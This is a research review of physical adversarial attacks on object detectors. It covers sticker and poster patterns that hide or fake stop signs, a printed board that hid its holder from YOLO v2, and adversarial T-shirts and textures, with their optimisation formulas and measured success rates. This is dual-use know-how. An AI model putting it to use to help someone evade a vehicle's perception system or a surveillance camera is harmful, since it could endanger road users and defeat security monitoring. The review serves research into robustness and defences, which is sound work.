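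Eykholt and colleagues report no run with an unaltered sign, so the table does not show how many frames the detectors would have missed anyway. YOLO v2 would probably have missed few, because 30 feet is close and the camera was pointing at the sign. The missing baseline is more of a problem for Faster R-CNN, which they ran at its default threshold of 80%, so a frame in which it was 75% confident of a stop sign counts as a success for the attack. For YOLO v2 they give the threshold as 10% in one place and mention a default of 25% in another, and either makes it much harder for the attack to succeed. They also say they ran the same videos through both detectors, but they do not explain why the numbers of frames differ.

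The distances also limit the conclusion. Filming began at 30 feet, closer than the 45 feet that the RP2 paper had given as the minimum stopping distance at 30 mph. A car that recognised the sign from 100 feet would have done so before the test's first frame. YOLO v2 missed the sign in 63.5% of frames but reported it in the other 84. Eykholt and colleagues replied that a real system would go by the majority of its predictions, but they had not tested such a system and left the question open.

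The researchers also tried the reverse, an appearing attack, with a sticker meant to make YOLO v2 report a stop sign where there was none. The optimisation first raised the detector's confidence that a box contained some object to 0.2, then raised the probability of "stop sign" in that box above 0.5. Their product, 0.1, is just enough for the detector to keep the box. With several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, filmed from within 10 feet, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary and had spent much less time on this attack than on hiding signs.

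### ShapeShifter and the sign that became a person

Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN directly, and wanted to choose what it would report instead of a stop sign. Their method, ShapeShifter, combines expectation over transformation with a loss that covers every proposed region:

$$\min_{x'}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T}\left[\frac1m\sum_{r_i\in \mathrm{rpn}(M_t(x'))} L_{F_i}\big(M_t(x'),y'\big)\right]+c\,\|\tanh(x')-x_o\|_2^2$$

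$M_t$ puts the sign into a background picture $x$ after a random transformation $t$, and the region proposal network, rpn, returns $m$ boxes. $L_{F_i}$ is the loss for the target label $y'$ in box $i$. Averaging over all the boxes pushes each one towards the same wrong label. Tanh keeps the pixel values in range. The last term, weighted by $c$, keeps the result close to the ordinary sign $x_o$, so a smaller $c$ gives a stronger and more visible pattern.

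Faster R-CNN discards many overlapping proposals before it labels the rest, and gradients cannot pass through that pruning. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the proposal stage normally at each iteration of the attack, treated the surviving boxes as fixed, and computed the gradient only through the classification stage. This approximation worked well enough in practice.

Chen and colleagues changed only the red area of the stop sign. Their distance measure treats changes to white and red areas equally, but people notice colour more readily on a light surface. Leaving the letters white allowed much larger changes to the red while a person could still read "STOP". The signs were still conspicuous, and one looks as if someone had painted a tennis ball on its corner. The researchers accepted that people would notice the patterns, as long as they could still read the sign correctly.

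The indoor test used 15 photographs of each sign, taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. With the "person" pattern, the detector reported a person in 13 photographs (87%) and a stop sign in only one. With the "sports ball" pattern, it also reported a stop sign in only one, but it reported a sports ball in only 6, because from close up it mostly labelled the sign a cake. An untargeted pattern succeeded in 11 photographs, usually by being labelled a clock. Both targeted patterns failed at 60 degrees, an angle that distorts the sign in a way the researchers had not simulated.

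Chen and colleagues counted any detection with a confidence of at least 30%, instead of the software's default of 50%, and described this as stricter on themselves. That is true for hiding the sign, because a weak "stop sign" detection then counts as a failure, but the lower threshold also raises the success rate for making the detector output a chosen label. Four of the 13 "person" detections had a confidence between 41% and 49%, so at the default threshold the targeted success rate would be 9 of 15, or 60%.

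Fainter patterns did much worse, and the one designed to make the detector label the sign "person" succeeded in only 2 of 15 photographs. The researchers printed the strong and faint patterns on different printers, which may account for some of the gap.

In the drive-by tests, each altered sign stood next to a real one in a car park, and a vehicle drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph. The detector processed every frame of the video and recognised the real sign in each one.

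| Pattern | Frames | Wrong label | Nothing reported | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 (person) | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 (sports ball) | 284 | 0 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 6 (bird) | 361 | 0 |

This is the strongest evidence from 2018 that a printed sign can defeat a detector. The comparison with the real sign rules out distance and poor light as explanations, and the test starts far enough away to matter for a car. The test also shows that hiding a sign is easier than choosing its label, since the detector reported a person, the intended label, in only 47% of the frames. But each row describes a single recording at low speed, and the detector was a general one trained on 80 everyday categories. Chen and colleagues questioned why a safety system would need some of these, such as sports balls.

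### Why one pattern transferred and another did not

Chen and colleagues also gave their indoor photographs to seven other detectors trained on the same categories. In total, the seven found the stop sign in 60 of 105 cases with the "person" pattern, 75 of 105 with the "sports ball" pattern and 102 of 105 with the untargeted one. These patterns appear much less effective than the RP2 poster, which had an 85.9% success rate indoors against Faster R-CNN, a detector that was not used to compute the poster.

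Chen and colleagues attributed ShapeShifter's poor transfer to the way it refines its pattern over many steps, because earlier work on classifiers had found that such attacks transfer badly. This cannot explain the difference from RP2, which also works in many steps. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two groups counted successful attacks. If a detector identified a stop sign with 60% confidence, Eykholt and colleagues counted the attack as a success, while Chen and colleagues counted it as a failure.

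The choice of detector mattered at least as much. The "person" pattern hid the sign from one version of Faster R-CNN in 14 of 15 photographs, but in none from another version that used a different network to extract features from the image. One of the detectors that resisted best used the same type of feature network as the surrogate, so similar networks do not guarantee that an attack will transfer. Eykholt and colleagues tried only one other detector, and their figure might have been far lower or higher with a different one.

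The patterns themselves may also help explain the difference in transfer. ShapeShifter left the white letters unchanged, while the RP2 poster could change any part of the sign. If other detectors rely on the lettering, they would recognise the sign more easily when the letters are unchanged. Nobody tested this, but the RP2 stickers, which left the word uncovered, did transfer less well than the poster. Outdoors, the stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in fewer than one frame in five, even with the generous threshold.

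### Longer distances, wider angles and a pole

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, a paper that reached its final form in 2019, set out to hide a stop sign at up to 25 metres and 60 degrees, with stickers over 20% to 25% of its surface. They attacked YOLO v3, a successor to YOLO v2 that is better at finding small objects, and Faster R-CNN. Their loss for hiding has three parts:

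$$\alpha\,C^{box}_N+\beta\,p_N+\frac{c}{\sum|v-v'|^2}$$

$C^{box}_N$ is the objectness of the box around the sign and $p_N$ is its stop-sign probability, so lowering either can make the detector miss the sign. The third part compares the detector's inner layers on two pictures that differ only in the stickers. The vectors $v$ and $v'$ summarise the features of the clean and the altered sign, and the term shrinks as the vectors move apart. The aim was to disturb the sign's features early in the network as well as change the final answer.

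They also made the backgrounds more plausible by searching the web for pictures of stop signs and roads, then pasting the altered sign where a real one had stood or beside the road where one might stand. In head-on tests from 5 to 25 metres, this raised the success rate against YOLO v3 from 31% to 53%, and the extra term for the inner layers raised it to 60%.

Outdoors, the hiding attack worked better from far away and from the side. Averaged over four angles, it succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. Averaged over distance, it succeeded in 83% of frames at 60 degrees and 60% head-on. Zhao and colleagues also tested an unaltered sign, since even a normal sign is harder to detect from far away and from the side. YOLO v3 found it in 93% to 100% of head-on frames, and in 72% in the hardest case, 60 degrees at 20 to 25 metres. Averaged over the four angles at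 that distance, it found the unaltered sign in about 85% of frames and the altered one in 11%, so ordinary misses explain only a small part of the attack's success there.

Zhao and colleagues argued that an attack's failures at close range matter less, since a car that first detects a stop sign at 10 metres may be unable to stop in time. They cited a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it would be about 5 metres at 30 km/h, the faster of their two test speeds. At that speed, an automated car with a short reaction time might still stop before the sign.

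For their appearing attack, they printed a poster 60 centimetres square, designed to make YOLO v3 detect a stop sign. YOLO v3 searches for objects at three scales, and they targeted the part that detects small objects because it has the fewest pixels to work with. The whole poster appears as a small object when it is far from the camera, but only its centre does up close, so they computed one pattern for the centre and another for the whole poster, and nested them together. On a cloudy day, the poster worked in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, from every angle. In sunshine, the rate dropped quickly beyond 15 metres, which they attributed to reflections.

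In the driving tests, a phone in the car filmed the signs from 25 metres away. At 30 km/h, the hiding attack succeeded in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% at a crossroads. The appearing attack succeeded in 76% and 78%, respectively. The paper's conclusion gives a success rate of over 72% at that speed, but the hiding attack at the crossroads fell below that.

Zhao and colleagues also present their range as a large advance over ShapeShifter, whose maximum they give as 12 metres. But that was the limit of ShapeShifter's indoor photographs, and its drive-by tests began about 60 metres away. Zhao and colleagues' real advance was to fool detectors with stickers instead of a poster, and from much wider angles. When they limited the stickers to a red like the sign's own so that they blended in, the success rate outdoors fell to about 30% against either detector.

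How well the stickers worked on other detectors again depended on which detector they were computed on. In outdoor tests, stickers computed on Faster R-CNN to hide the sign also worked on four other detectors, in 58% to 78% of frames. Those computed on YOLO v3 mostly worked on other detectors in less than 20% of frames, and in only 9% on Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN. The paper doesn't give the corresponding miss rates for an unaltered sign, so some of the successes may be ordinary misses.

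### Which of the objections held up

Attackers can plan for changes in distance and angle. Lu and colleagues were right that RP2's cropped images had hidden the problem, but once researchers built changes of size, position and slant into the optimisation, patterns worked throughout an approach to the sign. Attackers can also allow for imprecise bounding boxes. RP2 for detectors lowers the highest score in any box, and ShapeShifter trains its pattern on the boxes that the detector proposes.

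Context held up best. Zhao and colleagues tested the same kind of stickers indoors and outdoors, on signs with and without a pole, and repeated the comparison with 10,000 simulated images. These are the success rates for hiding the sign:

| Detector | Sign | Printed, indoors | Printed, outdoors | Simulated, indoors | Simulated, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | With pole | 92.4% | 53% | 89% | 73% |
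| YOLO v3 | Without pole | 100% | 76.6% | 97% | 87% |
| Faster R-CNN | With pole | 75.1% | 67% | 93% | 74% |
| Faster R-CNN | Without pole | 91.1% | 81% | 99% | 94% |

The sign is harder to hide on a pole in every column, and harder to hide outdoors for both detectors. A gap appears in both the printed results and the simulated images, so daylight may not fully explain it. A detector apparently finds a stop sign more easily where stop signs usually stand. Indoor rates, including the 92.4% in the paper's abstract, therefore overstate how well the stickers would work on a street.

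These experiments also support a weaker form of the natural defence idea, because no pattern reliably hid a sign from a detector without covering its whole face, most of its red area or about a fifth of its surface. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) found similar results in a much larger simulation. It tested three detectors on street photographs containing 14,651 signs, with digital patches matched to the slant and lighting of each sign. The attacks failed on most of the signs, although such attacks often succeed nearly every time in simpler simulations. Lighting and the exact position of the patch made the most difference, and perspective, which had worried Lu and colleagues, made less. The researchers had checked their rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch.

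Lu and colleagues had expected a pattern to fool a detector only occasionally at most, from the right viewpoint. ShapeShifter's drive-by tests were far more successful than that, but a recent trial of the same method came closer to the group's forecast. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that, as a test vehicle approached a printed ShapeShifter sign from 50 metres away, the sign fooled the vehicle's detector at 25 and 20 metres. A second network on the vehicle, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign at both distances. The researchers had computed the pattern only against the detector.

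## A printed board that hid the person holding it

Stop signs all have the same shape and lettering and almost the same colour, so an attacker can compute a pattern on one flat picture of a sign, but people have no standard appearance. In April 2019, Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium printed a pattern on a board about 40 centimetres square and filmed a person holding it in front of their body. The YOLO v2 detector found a person who had no board but failed to detect the person holding it.

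They believed nobody had tried this before on a category whose members vary so much. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) went further and called this work the first study of physical attacks on detectors, but that can't be right, since Wu and Lim's paper also cites the earlier attacks on stop signs.

### Why a person is harder to hide than a stop sign

Thys and colleagues listed four difficulties in hiding people from a detector. People differ in clothes, skin colour, size and pose. They appear in many settings, while a stop sign usually stands beside a street. They look different from the front and from behind. And a body has no fixed place for a patch, whereas an attacker can calculate exactly where one will sit on a stop sign.

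People appear in many different settings, which may also help the attacker, because the background is probably less useful for detecting a person than for detecting a stop sign.

Wu and colleagues also pointed out that a poster can cover a whole stop sign, while a pattern on a person's torso leaves the face, hands and legs in view. The detector can still use those parts to recognise a person, so the pattern has to outweigh them.

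### Computing the patch

Researchers attacking stop signs had mostly started from one picture of the sign and simulated different views of it. Thys and colleagues instead used photographs of many people from the INRIA dataset, which Dalal and Triggs had published in 2005 for research on pedestrian detection. The INRIA test set has 288 photographs showing 855 people, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Most are pedestrians shown at full length, as they might appear in surveillance footage. Thys and colleagues decided against COCO, a larger collection of everyday photographs, because its "person" label can apply to a single hand, which leaves no consistent place for a patch.

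They first ran YOLO v2 on the unaltered photographs to get a box around each person, then pasted the current patch at the centre of each box. Each time, they randomly rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, changed its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. This is expectation over transformation again, with real variation between people as well as simulated variation in the patch.

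The detector then processed the altered photographs in batches, and the optimisation adjusted the patch, which started as random pixels, to lower the loss

$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj},\qquad L_{obj}=\max(p_{obj,1},\ldots,p_{obj,n})$$

$L_{nps}$ is the non-printability score, in the version that uses the nearest printable colour, and $L_{tv}$ is the total variation. $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score among the detector's $n$ boxes. The researchers set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial.

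Because the boxes came from the detector, the method needed no hand-labelled data. Thys and colleagues noted that any photographs or video could be used. They presumed, but did not test, that a patch computed on footage of one place would work better there.

### Three scores to lower

The researchers tried three versions of the last term. One lowered the objectness score, one the class score for "person", and one the product of the two.

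Suppose a box around a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8. Their product is 0.72, above the threshold of 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used in their evaluation. If the patch lowers the "person" score to 0.2, the product falls to 0.18 and the detector no longer reports a person. But YOLO v2's class scores for a box add up to 1, so the other classes' scores now total 0.8. If the "teddy bear" score is 0.7, its product with the objectness is 0.63, and the detector reports a teddy bear. If the patch instead lowers the objectness to 0.3, the product for every class is at most 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the detector reports nothing.

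Lowering the class score therefore favours a pattern that looks like some other object. Thys and colleagues found that this approach tended to switch the label from "person" to another class, and that the detector recognised the patch itself as an object of that class. Lowering the product, which includes the class score, produced one patch that resembled a teddy bear to both the detector and people.

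A patch that makes a detector label a person as a teddy bear could still help an intruder if the surveillance system raises an alarm only for people. But Thys and colleagues noted that such a patch transfers less well to a model whose training data had no teddy bear class. A patch that lowers the objectness score avoids this problem and is less specific to any one class.

### How many people the detector still found

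Thys and colleagues evaluated the patches by pasting them into the INRIA test photographs, using the same process as in the optimisation. They also pasted in a patch of random noise as a control. Recall is the share of people that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Average precision combines the two over all confidence thresholds.

| Patch | Average precision | Recall at a threshold of 0.4 | Detections lost per 1,000 |
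|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random noise | 94.02% | 87.14% | 129 |
| Lowers the "person" score | 82.08% | 77.58% | 224 |
| Lowers the product | 42.8% | 39.31% | 607 |
| Lowers objectness | 25.53% | 26.46% | 735 |

The objectness patch worked best, and with it the detector found about one person in four. This is slightly surprising, because lowering the product attacks the final score directly. Thys and colleagues do not explain the gap, and they report results for only one patch of each kind, so part of it could come from chance in the optimisation.

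The patch that lowered only the "person" score did little better than noise, perhaps partly because the loss takes the highest "person" score in any box. A box over empty pavement can have a high "person" score even though its objectness is near zero. The detector discards such boxes, so the optimisation may be lowering the scores of boxes that would never have produced a detection.

The first row shows 100% because Thys and colleagues treated the detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs as the correct answers. The recall figures therefore exclude any pedestrian YOLO v2 missed in those photographs and include any object, such as a lamp post, that it mistook for a person. They measure how many of the original detections disappear, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

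The test also favours the patch because it uses the same detector, patch position and range of random changes as the optimisation, although the photographs are new.

The recall of 26.46% applies to single photographs. A camera films a passer-by in many frames, so the figure does not mean that about three in four intruders would go unnoticed. If ten frames were independent of each other, the chance of escaping detection in all ten would be $0.7354^{10}$, or about 5%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true chance would probably be higher, but the INRIA test does not measure how much higher.

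### Covering the body and fooling the detector

Any board hides part of the body, and that alone might make a detector miss someone. The noise patch, which gives an estimate of this effect, lowered recall by 12.86 percentage points. The objectness patch lowered it by 60.68 points more than the noise patch did, so by this estimate its pattern accounts for more than four fifths of the loss. For the patch that lowered only the "person" score, the pattern accounts for 9.56 points, less than the effect of covering the body.

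Random noise can itself make people harder to detect, however. Wu and colleagues compared several control patches on COCO photographs, using human labels as the correct answers. YOLO v2's average precision for people was 63.6% without a patch, 52% with random noise and 48% with plain grey. With their own pattern, which also lowered objectness, it was 10.7%. Grey reduced precision more than noise did, so a noise patch may understate the effect of covering someone. Even compared with grey, the pattern accounts for about 70% of the total loss.

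They also tried a crop from Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, because their pattern also looked like a crowd of people and umbrellas. The painting lowered YOLO v2's average precision to 43.4%, only a little below grey, and did no better than grey on several other detectors, so looking similar to a human eye was clearly not enough.

A test with printed patterns also suggests that covering the body has little effect on detection. In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), Cheng, Hu and colleagues had people hold up a 72 by 50 centimetre sheet, more than twice the area of the KU Leuven board. When the sheet showed random coloured blocks, YOLO v5 missed the person only 5% of the time, averaged over distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. Six other detectors had average miss rates between 4% and 19%.

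### The same method with very different scores

The INRIA test became a standard one, and later researchers often rerun the 2019 method as a baseline. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, still use the detector's own boxes as the correct answers. *DisPatch* (2025), which presents a defence, and Wei and colleagues report the detector's accuracy on clean photographs as well. These are the average precision figures for the 2019 method on INRIA, without any defence:

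| Detector | Study | No patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Thys and colleagues | 100% by construction | 25.53% |
| YOLO v2 | Yan and colleagues | 100% by construction | 5.66% |
| YOLO v3 | Yan and colleagues | 100% by construction | 13.89% |
| YOLO v3 | *DisPatch* | 91.0% | 49.8% |
| YOLO v5 | Yan and colleagues | 100% by construction | 13.39% |
| YOLO v5 | Wei and colleagues | 85.0% | 67.7% |
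| Faster R-CNN | Yan and colleagues | 100% by construction | 39.41% |
| Faster R-CNN | *DisPatch* | 96.3% | 51.0% |

The method looks devastating against YOLO v5 in one study and weak in another. The choice of correct answers can explain only part of such a gap. Patch size matters a great deal. In *DisPatch*, the patch's height was normally 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box, and raising this to 0.3 cut YOLO v3's average precision from 49.8% to under 10%. Training matters too. Wei and colleagues had trained their YOLO v5 further on INRIA, which may have made it better at recognising pedestrians in such photographs. An INRIA result therefore means little without the patch size and the details of the detector.

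The method still works on detectors released years after the original experiment. Yan and colleagues report an average precision of 16.24% on YOLO v8 and 15.78% on YOLO v9.

### What happened when people held the printed patch

All the INRIA figures come from patches pasted into stored photographs. For the printed board, Thys and colleagues published a demonstration video and a few still frames, and wrote that the patch "seems to work quite well". They gave no success rate and did not say how the result changed with distance or viewing angle. Wu and colleagues complained that Thys and colleagues had not quantified the attack's performance. That criticism is fair for the board but not for the pasted patches.

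Later researchers did count how often such a patch worked, and their results varied widely. For *DisPatch*, researchers recomputed the patch for each detector, printed it 12 inches (about 30 centimetres) square, attached it to a person and tested 600 video frames in total. Against YOLO v3, the attack succeeded in 99% of frames indoors, 80% in outdoor light and 100% in outdoor shade. Against Faster R-CNN, it succeeded in 36% to 43%. But they counted a success whenever the detector's confidence in the person was 0.9 or lower. A detection at 0.85 would have counted as a success, although a system with Thys and colleagues' threshold of 0.4 would have raised an alarm. They also gave no figures for the same person without the patch.

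Wei and colleagues used a stricter criterion, counting the attack as a failure if YOLO v5 detected the person at all, even with a box around only half the body. They photographed someone carrying the printed patch with six cameras, taking 20 pictures with each. The attack succeeded in 21 of the 120 pictures (17.5%), with rates ranging from 0% for an iPhone to 35% for a Canon camera. A printed patch of random noise never worked. The person, the patch and the place were the same for every camera, so much of the variation probably came from how each camera processes images. Thys and colleagues had added noise and changed the brightness during optimisation, but they had not simulated this processing.

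The holder also has to keep the board in the right place. When the best patch failed on the INRIA photographs, it was usually off-centre on the person. Thys and colleagues attributed this to the optimisation, which had always placed the patch at the centre of the box. They found that position seemed important for the printed board too. The board must also face the camera, so a second camera behind the person would not capture the patch.

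Thys and colleagues also reported that their patches did not transfer well to very different detectors such as Faster R-CNN, though they gave no figures. They suggested computing a patch on several detectors at once. But Wu and colleagues computed a pattern on YOLO v2 alone, and in stored images it lowered the average precision of one version of Faster R-CNN from 78.7% to 21.1% and of another from 82.2% to 21.5%. They had used 10,000 COCO photographs and a loss that penalised every high-scoring box instead of only the highest-scoring one. Either change might explain the better transfer.

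A board is stiff and conspicuous. Thys and colleagues believed that, with a good simulation of cloth, they could design a T-shirt print that made its wearer "virtually invisible" to surveillance cameras using YOLO. Their existing method was not enough to make such a shirt. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recomputed the patch on their own videos and printed it on a T-shirt for *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, it fooled YOLO v2 in only 18% of frames.

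## Clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors

The 2019 method simulated only a stiff sheet like the board, but a T-shirt folds when its wearer moves. This partly explains the method's 18% success rate on cloth. Xu and colleagues raised the rate to 57%, partly by simulating the folds. Later researchers worked on the board's other limits, such as its narrow range of viewing angles and its garish look.

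### Recording how a T-shirt wrinkles

Xu and colleagues printed a chequerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people moving in it. Software found the corners where the squares meet, up to 128 in each frame, and matched them between pairs of frames. The matched corners show how far those points on the cloth moved. To estimate the movement of all the other points, the researchers used a thin plate spline, a standard formula for smooth bending:

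$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U\big(\|\hat p_i-p\|_2\big),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

Here $p$ is a point with horizontal position $\phi$ and vertical position $\psi$, and $\Delta(p)$ is its horizontal shift. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical shift. The terms with $a$ move, stretch or slant the whole pattern evenly. The sum bends it, with one term for each of the $n$ corners $\hat p_i$. Solving a set of linear equations gives the values of $a$ and $c$ that move the corners to their positions in the second frame.

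The rest of the method is expectation over transformation, with these deformations added to the usual random changes of size, brightness and blur. The attack lowers the highest "person" probability in any box for YOLO v2, and pushes every box towards the label "background" for Faster R-CNN.

Cloth also changes the colours of a print. Xu and colleagues printed 960 colours on a T-shirt, photographed them and fitted a quadratic formula that predicts how each one will look, rather than penalising unprintable colours. They kept the penalty on total variation, but the weight that worked better in simulation worked worse on a real shirt. With a weight of 1, the pattern fooled YOLO v2 in 82% of simulated frames but only 51% of frames when someone wore it. With a weight of 3, the figures were 74% and 57%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the camera, which may not capture sharp patterns well.

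To test the adversarial T-shirt on people, Xu and colleagues filmed 24 videos, totaling 928 frames, in an elevator, a hallway, a street and one other indoor location. In each video, two or three people walked together, one of them wearing the shirt. Some of the wearers and places had not appeared in the training videos. A frame counts as a success only if the detector misses the wearer and still finds the person in ordinary clothes. Xu and colleagues do not state how many people wore the shirt.

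| Pattern on the T-shirt | Detector | Simulated | Worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch method | YOLO v2 | 24% | 18% |
| New method without wrinkles | YOLO v2 | 48% | 37% |
| New method with wrinkles | YOLO v2 | 74% | 57% |
| 2019 patch method | Faster R-CNN | 22% | 14% |
| New method without wrinkles | Faster R-CNN | 34% | 26% |
| New method with wrinkles | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |

For worn shirts, simulating wrinkles accounts for about half of the improvement over the 2019 method on YOLO v2 and nearly two thirds on Faster R-CNN. The researchers recomputed the 2019 patch on their own footage at the same size, so the rest of the improvement presumably comes from the colour formula and from placing the pattern more accurately in the video.

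Both detectors reported a person only when their confidence was at least 0.7. At that threshold they found over 97% of people in ordinary clothes, so their usual misses explain little of the result. But a system with a lower threshold would probably have detected the wearer more often.

The T-shirt's success also depended on movement and posture. In separate tests with five other people, the success rate against YOLO v2 was 63% for someone running on the spot, 53% for someone crouching and 32% for someone sitting, a posture that hides more of the print. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which modelled the curve of the body as well as wrinkles, reports success rates against YOLO v2 of up to 100% for a wearer standing still and 77% for one in motion, compared with 86.56% in simulation.

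### One pattern for several detectors

Xu and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each detector. In simulation, each pattern fooled the other detector in 13% of frames or fewer, so they also computed a single pattern for both:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\|w-\frac{\mathbf 1}{N}\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\,g(\delta)$$

Here $\phi_i(\delta)$ is the average loss of pattern $\delta$ on detector $i$, $g$ is the total variation, and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1. The inner maximisation gives more weight to whichever detector the pattern currently fools least, and the term with $\gamma$ keeps the weights close to equal. The resulting pattern fooled YOLO v2 in 53% of simulated frames and Faster R-CNN in 47%, compared with 60% and 32% when the weights were fixed as equal.

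Wu and colleagues tested transfer on a much larger scale. Their loss covers all the boxes that a detector considers:

$$L_{obj}(P)=\mathbb E_{\theta,I}\sum_i \max\{S_i(\mathcal R_\theta(I,P))+1,\,0\}^2$$

The function $\mathcal R_\theta$ pastes patch $P$ onto the people in image $I$ after random changes $\theta$. $S_i$ is the raw score of box $i$, and a positive score means that the box contains an object or a person. Boxes with scores of 2, 0 and −3 add 9, 1 and 0 to the loss, respectively. Once a box's score falls below −1, it no longer affects the optimisation, which continues to lower the scores that are still above −1.

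These are some of the average precision figures for people in COCO photographs with digitally pasted patches:

| Patch computed on | YOLO v2 | YOLO v3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 63.6% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Plain grey patch | 48% | 65.6% | 50% |
| YOLO v2 | 10.7% | 18.1% | 21.5% |
| YOLO v3 | 20% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 22.6% | 40.2% | 23.5% |
| All three together | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.2% |

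The patch computed on YOLO v2 worked slightly better against Faster R-CNN than the patch computed on Faster R-CNN itself. In every column of results, it also beat the patch computed on all three detectors together, so adding detectors to the optimisation does not guarantee better transfer.

The patterns were much less effective on real shirts than in digital tests. Wu and colleagues printed eight versions on shirts and photographed one person at ten places, from the front and back and at two distances, for a total of 360 pictures including controls. The best shirts hid the wearer from YOLO v2 about half the time, meaning that the detector drew no box at all for the person, but they did not transfer well to other detectors. The digital tests used a different measure, average precision, so the drop in effectiveness can't be measured exactly.

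To find out where the effect was lost, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls". They printed 20 photographs, laid small printed patches on the people in them and photographed the result. The dolls had no folds or changes of posture, yet the patches worked only slightly better on them than on life-size posters. The researchers concluded that the camera causes most of the loss between simulation and print, through pixelation, image processing and compression. This explains the results for posters better than those for shirts, where the cloth also moves.

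Wu and colleagues also tried simulating wrinkles with thin plate splines, but this made the patterns less effective, both digitally and on shirts. They blamed the harder optimisation. They had also generated random crumpling, whereas Xu and colleagues had recorded the wrinkles of a real T-shirt. The random crumpling may have been less like the folds in Wu and colleagues' shirts, but neither group tested the other's version.

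### A texture for every viewing angle

Xu and colleagues' T-shirt had its pattern on the chest, so it worked well only up to about 20 degrees from straight ahead, and its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees. Covering the garment with copies of a patch makes the pattern visible from more angles, but the camera then sees pieces of several copies, and the patch was not optimised to work in those combinations. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured this problem on the INRIA photographs in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. The whole KU Leuven patch lowered YOLO v2's average precision from 100% to 35.2%, but randomly cut pieces of the tiled patch, pasted in at the same size, lowered it only to 82.7%.

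They therefore wanted a texture in which any piece would work, and called it AdvTexture. They began by training a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a pattern. It favours a piece $\tilde\tau$ according to how well it fools the detector:

$$p_{adv}(\tilde\tau)\propto e^{-U(\tilde\tau)},\qquad U=\frac1\beta\,(U_{obj}+\alpha\,U_{TV})$$

$U_{obj}$ is the detector's average confidence, and $U_{TV}$ is a version of total variation. A piece that lowers the detector's confidence has a lower $U$, so the generator should produce it more often. Another term rewards variety, so that the generator does not produce only one pattern. Because the network applies the same operations at every position, it can produce cloth of any size, and pieces from different places are statistically alike.

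The researchers then froze the generator and searched for the best input to it. They used a small square block of numbers, 4 by 4 positions, and treated its opposite edges as joined:

$$z(i,j)=z_{local}(i \bmod 4,\; j \bmod 4)$$

In each round, the optimisation cut a window from a random place in the block and improved the block for that window. A window that ran off the right edge continued from the left, and one that ran off the bottom continued from the top, so the optimisation also covered the joins that appear when the block is repeated to make a continuous texture. Randomly cut pieces of the finished texture lowered YOLO v2's average precision to 36.2%, almost as low as the whole KU Leuven patch did. Without the search for the best input, average precision was 47%.

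A tailor made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed polyester. Two men and one woman wore them and turned in a full circle 2 metres from the camera, once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway. This gave 192 frames per garment. For each frame, the researchers recorded whether the attack worked at each of nine confidence thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and averaged the results. The digital figures below are the detector's average precision on images with pieces of the texture pasted in, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

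| Detector | Average precision, digital | Success rate, worn T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 36.2% | 74.3% |
| YOLO v3 | 51.1% | 70.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 41.9% | 93.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 49.2% | 85.5% |

A shirt with random colours succeeded 8.7% of the time against YOLO v2 and never against the other three detectors. Against YOLO v2, the adversarial T-shirt almost always worked from the front and back but worked less well from the side, where the camera sees less cloth. The amount of cloth also mattered for other garments. A dress succeeded 89.3% of the time and a skirt 28.7%.

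The YOLO v3 result depended on Hu, Huang and colleagues halving the size of the frames before giving them to the detector. YOLO v3 has separate parts for objects of different sizes, and at full resolution the wearers were outside the size range that the texture had mainly been trained against. The operator of a real camera would not shrink the frames to help an attacker.

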